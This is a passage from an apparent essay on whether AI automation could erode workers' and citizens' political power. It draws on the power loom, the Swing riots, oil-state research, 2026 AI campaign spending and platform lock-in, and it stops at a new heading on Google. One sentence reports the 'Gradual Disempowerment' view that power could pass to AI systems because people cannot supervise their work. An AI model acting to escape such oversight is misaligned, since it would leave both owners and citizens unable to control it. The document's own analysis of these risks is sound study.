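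This protection fails if something other than people limits progress. If a developer has more good ideas than computing power to test them, losing half its researchers may slow it only slightly. It also fails if AI learns to do the steering. Each time an engineer corrects a model, she may leave a record of judgement that had existed only in her head, and the company could use these records to train the next model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café manager loses her position in the same way.

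Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems were helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems. Scientists are still involved, so his statement fits the 88 per cent figure from the month before. But it suggests that the company's need for human researchers could change within a few generations of models, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

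Kavukcuoglu also said Google would keep humans overseeing its AI. A small team chosen by management could do that, so the promise does little to preserve the bargaining power of the rest of the staff.

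## What did earlier waves of automation do to workers' power?

Automation has allowed employers to replace skilled workers before. Those episodes give some idea of whether people who are no longer needed in production also lose political influence.

### Weavers and the power loom

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Many spinners lost their work, but the plentiful, cheap yarn created well-paid jobs weaving it into cloth on handlooms at home. Many spinners took up weaving.

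The weavers fared worse when their work was automated. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that their average pay fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Adjusted for prices, their pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, at low wages, and there was little other work nearby. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work, where they would lose control over their hours.

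The power loom can't have caused all of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, 56,000 more weavers than in 1806. Machines probably still did less than half of the weaving when pay collapsed. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so overcrowding presumably explains much of the early fall, and the power loom then kept pay from recovering.

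Weavers had no lawful way to resist. The government stopped workers from bargaining collectively, while factory owners could agree not to hire anyone who had quit another local mill. Fewer than one man in ten could vote. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers who called themselves Luddites broke machines in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. The authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813.

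Weavers also petitioned Parliament for help. When it did little, more of them began to demand the vote. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, and soldiers broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Workers' position improved after about 1850, when most of the weavers who had earned good money in 1800 were already dead. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the improvement to the new kinds of work that railways and heavy industry created, and to workers gaining voting rights and unions that could negotiate for them.

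### Did workers as a whole fall behind?

Historians disagree about what happened outside weaving. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

In Allen's explanation, new technology made capital scarce and raised the rate of profit from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested much of this profit, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. On this account, wages would have recovered even if workers had never won the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson, however, think workers' new political and bargaining power was essential to the recovery.

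Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the pause in wage growth was much smaller than Allen claimed. In newer data, output per worker grew by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and Allen's own wage series shows a rise of 18 per cent, not 12. Other historians have estimated that wages grew by 35 or even 46 per cent over the same years, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

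Crafts also objects to the prices Allen used to calculate labour's share of income. Suppose a mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week. The price of cloth falls from a shilling a yard to sixpence, and the price of bread stays the same. Her wage buys no more bread than before, but it now buys 20 yards of the mill's cloth instead of 10. The price of bread matters for her standard of living, while the price of cloth matters for how she and the mill's owner divide the income from selling it.

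With this correction, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4 per cent. The profit share still grew, from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

If Crafts is right, the industrial revolution is a poor precedent for the first step of the argument about AI, in which automation moves income from workers to owners. It is a better precedent for the later steps, because factory owners grew rich first and gained political influence afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson add that the factory owners' interests conflicted with workers' interests more directly than the aristocracy's did.

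### Threshing machines and riots

Farm labourers had more effect on politics than the Luddites did. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread to 45 counties. Rioters burned barns and haystacks, smashed machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing".

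Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for evidence of the machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of the parishes where they found a machine and in 13.6 per cent of the others.

This comparison could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else about a parish led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay, so soil affected where machines went for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. With this method, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas a simple regression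 gives fewer than 0.4.

Caprettini and Voth attribute this large gap partly to machines missing from their data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. The soil method could also exaggerate the effect if labourers in wheat-growing parishes had some other grievance in 1830. This is less likely because those parishes had been no more riotous than others in earlier decades. It is therefore fairly certain that machines led to riots, but uncertain how many riots each machine caused.

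Labourers who could leave were less likely to riot. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land where labourers used to keep animals. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. A poor harvest had also helped create the conditions for unrest.

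### Did the riots win anyone the vote?

At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote in 1830, and big industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament. The Whigs proposed a limited reform bill, the Tories opposed it, and the general election of spring 1831 became in effect a referendum on the bill.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the 1831 results with those of earlier elections. Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. Their average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, although by these figures it is closer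 to two fifths.

Aidt and Franck's other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole increase. One of these used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent to predict how many riots a constituency saw, because the riots spread along the roads from there. That method becomes much less reliable once they control for latitude and longitude. But they also found that the riots didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots. The riots would have predicted that result if they had simply happened in places that already favoured reform.

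Together, the two studies link machines to riots and riots to the Reform Act of 1832. This is the strongest historical evidence that workers who lose their jobs to machines can change who holds political power. The labourers themselves, however, gained no political power. The act gave the vote to men with enough property and raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. Aidt and Franck think voters wanted to satisfy discontented members of the middle and upper classes before those people could ally with the rioters. The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. Most farm labourers couldn't vote until 1884.

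The riots also mattered at only one of the five stages at which the bill could have failed. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, by Aidt and Franck, examines an earlier vote in the House of Commons, which the bill survived in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Rural riots had no detectable influence on how members voted. Violence in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more, and members also supported the bill if their own county stood to gain seats. Most members didn't live in the constituencies they represented, which may be why burning haystacks worried them less than local voters were worried. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, also reports support from other countries for the theory that elites share power when they fear revolution, but in this case organised, peaceful pressure was at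 least as important.

The labourers may have had more influence over the adoption of machines than over Parliament. The 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred. The published article doesn't repeat this finding, so the evidence is weak. If the finding holds, people without votes or unions slowed automation by making it dangerous for their employers.

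### Telephone operators and factory workers

By the twentieth century, displaced workers in rich countries could usually vote, and many had other jobs to go to. In the 1920s, connecting telephone calls by hand was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanised more than half of its telephone network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) uses this gradual change to compare cities.

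When a city switched to dialling, most of its jobs for young telephone operators soon disappeared. But women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to find work as those before them, because offices hired more clerical staff and service businesses such as restaurants grew. Ten years after the switch, women who had been operators when it happened were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have left work or to be in a lower-paid occupation.

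The operators kept their new right to vote but lost much of their leverage over their employer. In April 1919, a strike by operators in New England had stopped most of the region's telephone service for six days and won them a raise. A strike could do far less damage once callers could dial for themselves. Caprettini and Voth point out that such changes were gradual and affected a small part of the workforce, whereas the loss of threshing took winter work from the largest group of workers in most English counties.

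Factory workers gained power in the same decades that their employers were installing a great deal of machinery. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu, uses opinion polls going back to 1936 to study how unions affected incomes. Union households earned roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than similar households without a union member. At their mid-century peak, unions drew many of their members from less educated families, so this premium narrowed the gap between rich and poor. The paper concludes that unions explain a significant part of the large fall in income inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

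To separate the effect of unions from other changes, researchers studied two periods when the government helped unions grow. Congress protected the right to organise in 1935, and during the Second World War the government supported union membership in return for promises not to strike. Mechanisation therefore didn't prevent workers from gaining power while employers and the government still needed them. But the wartime bargain depended on that need, because a strike in an arms factory would have delayed the war effort.

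### Robots and elections

Industrial robots have mostly displaced manufacturing workers. Acemoglu and Johnson cite evidence that robots and other digital automation reduced employment and real earnings among people who had specialised in the automated tasks. These workers could already vote, and several studies cover how they voted.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). They estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots arrived, rather than using current jobs, because someone who had lost a factory job to a robot might by then be driving a van. They combined this with how easily those jobs could be automated and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely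 to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and other cultural questions. Because the measure is a prediction, it doesn't show that any particular voter had lost work to a robot.

In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labour markets in the United States and found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 where employers had installed more robots, after allowing for trade and other explanations. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Fewer than 80,000 votes decided the three states, so even a small effect could have changed the result. Because the study compares places rather than people, it can't show that the workers whom robots displaced were the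 ones who switched their votes.

Displaced workers may therefore have helped choose a president, but they gained no say over which robots companies installed. They often didn't vote for compensation either. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, calls this a puzzle, because many of the right-wing populist parties that gained support because of automation don't favour more generous welfare. One explanation is that people who lose a job also lose status and purpose, which welfare payments can't replace.

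Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. People who valued their work for its purpose, company or status were generally less negative about AI's political effects than people who worked mainly for the money. But their pessimism about politics and their belief that the system is "rigged" rose more steeply when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show that fear of AI caused the distrust. If the fear did cause it, politicians could gain many angry voters without those voters gaining any more control over AI.

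### What carries over to AI?

In the long run, people kept finding other work. Spinners became weavers, young women who might have been telephone operators became typists, and later generations of British workers found jobs on the railways. Governments also still needed people to pay taxes and fight wars. So even when workers lost their jobs or went decades without wage growth, employers and governments continued to depend on workers as a group.

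AI might remove that condition. If it could do most jobs, including new ones, displaced workers would have no other work to move into, and governments might need fewer taxpayers and soldiers. None of these episodes shows what would happen in that case. The Swing riots come closest, because the labourers had little winter work left to withhold and still frightened voters into supporting reform. But their influence came from the threat of disorder, and the reform gave the vote to other people.

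The usual reply is that people have often predicted the end of work and have always been wrong. The economist David Ricardo had earlier told Parliament that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he warned that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do everything workers did. In 1927 the US labour secretary, James Davis, asked whether machines were simply making workers unnecessary, but as Jacobs notes, jobs have persisted.

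Some economists expect the same with AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) presents a model in which workers displaced by AI stay employed by moving to tasks that AI can't do, including helping to build AI, although their wages fall while the economy grows. This result depends on AI companies continuing to need people, and those companies are already trying to automate their own research.

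The failed predictions are good evidence against expecting mass unemployment soon. They are weaker evidence about a machine that can do nearly everything, because nobody has built one, and Ricardo's warning applied only to that case. Relying on precedent has also made people too optimistic. After the spinning machines, many economists came to believe that new machinery would always be as painless, but the machines that followed hurt the handloom weavers.

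## Does economic power become political power over AI?

If AI companies come to produce much of a country's income, everyone else might lose influence over what those companies do, even if they keep the vote. How likely this is depends on why the rich and powerful made concessions to people with less money in the past.

### Why elites share power

In the nineteenth century, the elites of most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax the elites. In Britain, taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent by 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. The vote made their promise of redistribution believable, whereas handing out money would often have failed because poor people had no reason to believe that the payments would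 continue once the danger had passed.

To see how their model works, suppose four fifths of the population are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rich earn 300, so the average is 100. The highest workable tax rate is 40 per cent, because at higher rates people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach. If the government taxes everyone at that rate and shares out the money equally, each poor person ends up with 70. If the poor revolt, they seize everything but destroy half of it, which leaves them with 62.5 each. They can revolt only in certain years, for instance when they are well organised.

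In a dangerous year the elite has to offer something, because a poor person would get 62.5 a year from revolt and only 50 otherwise. The most it can offer without giving up power is to pay the full tax whenever there is danger. If one year in five is dangerous, this offer is worth about as much to her as a steady 55.6 a year, assuming she values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. She would rather revolt, so the elite gives her the vote, which brings her 70 every year. If four years in five are dangerous, the same offer is worth 66.4, so the elite can keep its power by paying the tax.

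People who constantly threaten the elite are therefore more likely to get money than the right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, introduced a welfare state.

In the example, a revolt that destroyed more than 60 per cent of the economy would leave the poor with less than the 50 they already have. The elite would then have no reason to offer them money or the vote. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could have the same effect by making revolts hopeless.

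But the model explains how people win the vote and assumes they never lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson know that coups happen, but think it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have voting rights and parties. The model is therefore more worrying for people in dictatorships than for Americans or Europeans. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class helped extend the vote, especially to women. The Reform Act of 1832 fits this mixed account, since petitions and peaceful meetings swayed Parliament at least as much as riots did.

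Taxes may give citizens a more peaceful kind of leverage. A ruler who needs money has to bargain with the people who have it, and many historians think representative government in England and France grew out of such bargains. Governments have also needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

### A state that doesn't need its citizens

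In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if governments no longer needed people to collect taxes, run offices or keep order. They distinguish explicit ways of keeping a government working in people's interests, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the government can't do these things unless large numbers of them cooperate. They suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

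Automation could weaken citizens' influence over their government in three ways. If AI produced most of the economy's output, it would also generate most of the tax revenue, and a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. If AI ran much of the police and the army, fewer people could refuse an order, and the government could detect and stop protests early. And if AI drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them.

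This could happen without anyone planning it. A government that kept people in these jobs might fall behind rival countries, and companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money on political support for more automation. Elections could continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and safe but can no longer steer the government. In the worse outcome, they also lose basic freedoms.

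Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason. They anticipate the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, and reply that this demand won't help if nobody has a financial reason to fund schools.

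A simple tax system illustrates the incentive. Suppose a country earns 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, so it collects 18 from workers and 8 from owners. AI then doubles national income to 200, but total wages fall to 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 |
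| Wage earners' share of revenue | 69% | 14% |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra revenue if capital income rises by a tenth | 0.8 | 3.6 |

Before automation, the government gains more than twice as much revenue from a policy that raises wages by a tenth as from one that raises capital income by a tenth. After automation, it gains six times as much from the policy that raises capital income. But workers can still vote the government out, and because its revenue has risen from 26 to 42, it can afford to be generous to them.

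Tax systems are still a long way from this. According to Drago and Laine, taxes on company profits made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They propose tracking the share of revenue that comes from company profits to see whether the curse is taking hold.

Drago and Laine expect companies and governments to hold this power, at least for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could pass to the AI systems themselves, because people couldn't supervise so much work done so fast. If that happened, the owners of AI companies would eventually lose control along with everyone else.

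Both accounts also depend on AI becoming good enough to replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes the danger seriously but treats it as unlikely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he calls the breakdown of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy a "tail risk".

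### What happened in oil states?

Some governments already get much of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them export oil.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, rating how democratic each was from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion, past government and other differences, he estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored 1.5 points lower because of it. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops didn't. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and brings governments little money directly.

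The effect was largest in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. If income per person had been $800, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points over five years. At $8,000 the loss is only 0.16. Large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested whether taxation explains oil's effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so tax dependence may explain some of the effect but probably not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Ross's measure includes taxes on company profits, so it doesn't separate a government funded by millions of taxpayers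 from one funded by four AI companies.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that researchers can't measure, such as a history of weak government. So they followed each country over time, using some data going back to 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. It generally didn't, and in many of their tests it became more democratic. Ross himself had reported in a footnote to his article that oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself.

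In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data contain little information about oil. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country only with itself over time.

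One explanation for the change is that more of the oil money began going to governments. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and rulers could then spend the money on lower taxes and patronage.

Later research mostly supports some form of the resource curse. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied a good deal with the region and its institutions. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last. Guyana is one exception. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that the country's huge oil discovery had not transformed its politics in the way the theory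 predicts.

Norway is the exception that Drago and Laine discuss most. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

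This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, but Norway's example isn't conclusive. About 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so it has always needed productive citizens. It also needs them to staff its army, schools and ministries. A government with highly capable AI might not need its citizens for revenue or labour.

AI also differs from oil in that its income goes to private companies and a government has to tax it, while oil revenue often goes straight to the government. On Andersen and Ross's account, AI would then resemble oil before the 1970s, when companies kept most of the profits and there was no strong curse. But the logic of tax bargaining suggests that a government that relied on a few AI companies for most of its revenue would have to bargain with them, particularly if they could move their profits abroad. The oil studies measure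 whether rulers escape their citizens' control, not whether companies gain control over rulers.

### Generosity without power

Some oil-rich rulers have been generous to their people anyway. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, and each later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

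Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to organised movements that tried to overthrow the central government. In Oman, the threat gave the ruler a reason to spend oil money on winning people over. Comparing countries around the world, they found that oil states that faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that didn't. Movements that only wanted independence for one region had no such effect, and neither did threats in countries without oil.

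This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite that can easily afford to pay people doesn't have to give them power. Eibl and Hertog expect oil rulers to prefer welfare to political reform for this reason. Oman's citizens got clinics and schools while the sultan kept control, which is close to the Turing trap that Brynjolfsson feared. Drago and Laine add that AI could make this bargain unreliable, because a ruler who could detect every plot and put down every uprising would have less reason to keep paying.

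### What about pensioners?

Retired people are the most obvious counterexample to all these theories. They do little paid work, and in many countries they depend on taxes that younger people pay. Yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Retired people vote at high rates and can easily tell whether a government has kept its promises to them. If millions of them can defend their income for decades without working, people who lose their jobs could also keep their political influence.

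The objection works well against the claim that people need jobs to have influence. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about what happens when the government needs hardly anyone. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and would otherwise have to support their own parents. Many people also feel that pensioners have earned their money. A 25-year-old who had never found work would have the same vote but not the same history of contributions.

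Pensioners have also used their influence mainly to protect their incomes and health care. Displaced workers who followed their example might secure a generous payment from AI profits without gaining any say in how companies train AI. But retired people can vote on other matters too, and a large group of voters with free time could cause serious problems for an AI company they disliked.

### Whose wishes become law?

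Voters might already have less influence than their numbers suggest. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy between 1981 and 2002. It used opinion polls to estimate how much support each proposal had among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile. It also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed each proposal, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

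Middle-income people appeared influential when Gilens and Page looked at them alone, but their influence fell almost to zero once the analysis accounted for affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four fifths did.

Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influence policy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 proposals where the groups disagreed, the affluent got what they wanted 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent.

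The two results are compatible, because a group can win about half of its disputes and still have an advantage on issues where its support is much stronger than the other group's. But the critics showed that the advantage is much smaller in practice than the idea of an American oligarchy suggests. The debate is also of little use for judging the influence of AI companies' owners, because someone at the 90th percentile of income is typically a well-paid professional whose own job AI might replace. The evidence on organised interest groups is more relevant. Gilens and Page found that these groups had substantial influence, and Branham and colleagues' count of disputes between income groups did not test that finding.

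Even when four fifths of the affluent supported a change, it failed more often than it succeeded. American government makes it much easier to block a law than to pass one. This helps AI companies that want to avoid new federal rules but hinders them when they want Congress to act, as many did in 2026.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Several US states have passed their own AI laws, and much of the industry would like Congress to replace them with a single national framework. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a national framework as the consistent demand behind the industry's campaign spending. Companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow them down and help China. An earlier bill included a provision overriding state laws, but the Senate had already removed it, so supporters needed a friendlier Congress.

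They spent the money through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). A $250 million figure also circulated, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

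The AI industry was divided. The network Leading the Future wanted light regulation and the single national framework. Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

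The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

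Leading the Future spent less than the other side and got the result it wanted, but this was not much of a victory for light regulation, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The group may have gained more from the warning to other politicians. A state legislator considering writing an AI law now knows that it could bring millions of dollars of advertising against her, but also that the other camp might spend even more to support her.

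In the general election, the competitive race the industry spent the most on was the Senate contest in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million.

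White lists the competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, and nine of them attracted AI money. AI groups backed the loser in six and the winner in two. One of those two winners, in Colorado, had support from the camp that wanted stricter rules. In the ninth race, in North Carolina, Leading the Future helped a Republican win her primary, but a group campaigning for stronger AI rules then spent money against her, and she lost.

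Win rates that include safe seats exaggerate how much political spending affects elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry's main network claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 per cent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. Such spending can't change who wins, though it may earn some gratitude from the winners.

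Voters were even less friendly to data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres also helped Democrats win control of Congress. But Americans had not necessarily turned against AI as a whole. In May, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* had found that a majority seemed optimistic about AI's overall effects, although the answers depended on how pollsters framed the question.

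These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim that wealth buys political power. The industry spent heavily, voters noticed, and most of its candidates in close races lost. Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics wasn't working. But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans, and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Nine races are also too few to measure the effect of money on votes.

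The sums were small compared with what the industry could spend. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $79 million in revenue in about ten hours. More advertising wouldn't necessarily have helped, since voters who dislike data centres may dislike a candidate more when they learn who pays for her campaign. But a company that fails in one election can easily afford to try something else in the next.

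### Influence between elections

Election results show whether companies can choose lawmakers, but much of what an AI company wants from government depends on decisions that few voters follow, such as how an official words a safety rule, whether a regulator investigates a complaint and who gets a contract. Public hostility therefore matters less in these decisions than in elections.

Lobbyists try to influence officials all year. They provide some expertise, which governments badly need on a subject as technical as AI, but clients also pay them for access to officials. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 per cent, although their knowledge of policy had not changed.

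People also move from the industry into government. For his second term, President Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and crypto. An official with such a background may understand the technology better than a career civil servant, but may also share the industry's view of what is reasonable without anyone having to persuade him.

A company may not need lobbyists if the government depends on its success. When AI investment supports much of a country's growth, a politician who slows it down risks being blamed for lost jobs and falling share prices. Military competition adds to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI quickly for fear of falling behind their rivals, and the industry appeals to the same fear when it argues about China. Five weeks before voters showed how unpopular data centres were, Trump promised never to stifle AI.

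AI companies depend on governments too. They need export licences, electricity, building permits and courts that enforce their contracts, and a government can make business very hard for a supplier it dislikes, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. This dependence protects voters only if the government uses its leverage on their behalf.

The ballot measures suggest that ordinary people can withhold their consent to data centres as well as their work. An AI company can replace an engineer with software, but it still needs somewhere to put its computers, usually near people who can vote on whether they want them. A few towns can't do much by refusing, because the company will build elsewhere. If most places refused, they could slow the whole industry, but a vote on a data centre gives residents no say in what the company trains there.

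## What do platform markets show about owners deciding for users?

A town can vote on a data centre, but a few private owners set the rules for the search engines and social networks that billions of people use. These platforms are the closest precedent for widely used AI models, and their history shows how owners act when users find it hard to leave.

### Why users stay

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Switching costs are whatever a user loses by moving to a competitor, such as old photos or the time it takes to learn a new system. Together, network effects and switching costs can tip a market towards one company and keep it there.

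Suppose 100 people choose between two messaging apps. Each person scores an app by its quality plus 0.1 points for every user. App A has a quality of 2 and app B a quality of 4. With 60 people on A and 40 on B, both apps score 8 and nobody has a reason to move. If one person then moves to A, it scores 8.1 and B scores 7.9, so others follow until everyone uses A. Each person then gets 12 points, but would have got 14 if everyone had chosen B.

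A's owner can now do many things that users dislike. Anyone who left alone would get an app worth about 4 points, so the owner could make A worse by nearly 8 points before people started to leave. If each person who left also lost photos and contacts worth 3 points, the owner could make A worse by nearly 11 points. Without network effects, A would score 2 and B would score 4, and the same loss would let the owner make A worse by only 1 point. In practice, people can use two apps at once or move as a group, which reduces the owner's freedom.

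### How Google stayed the default

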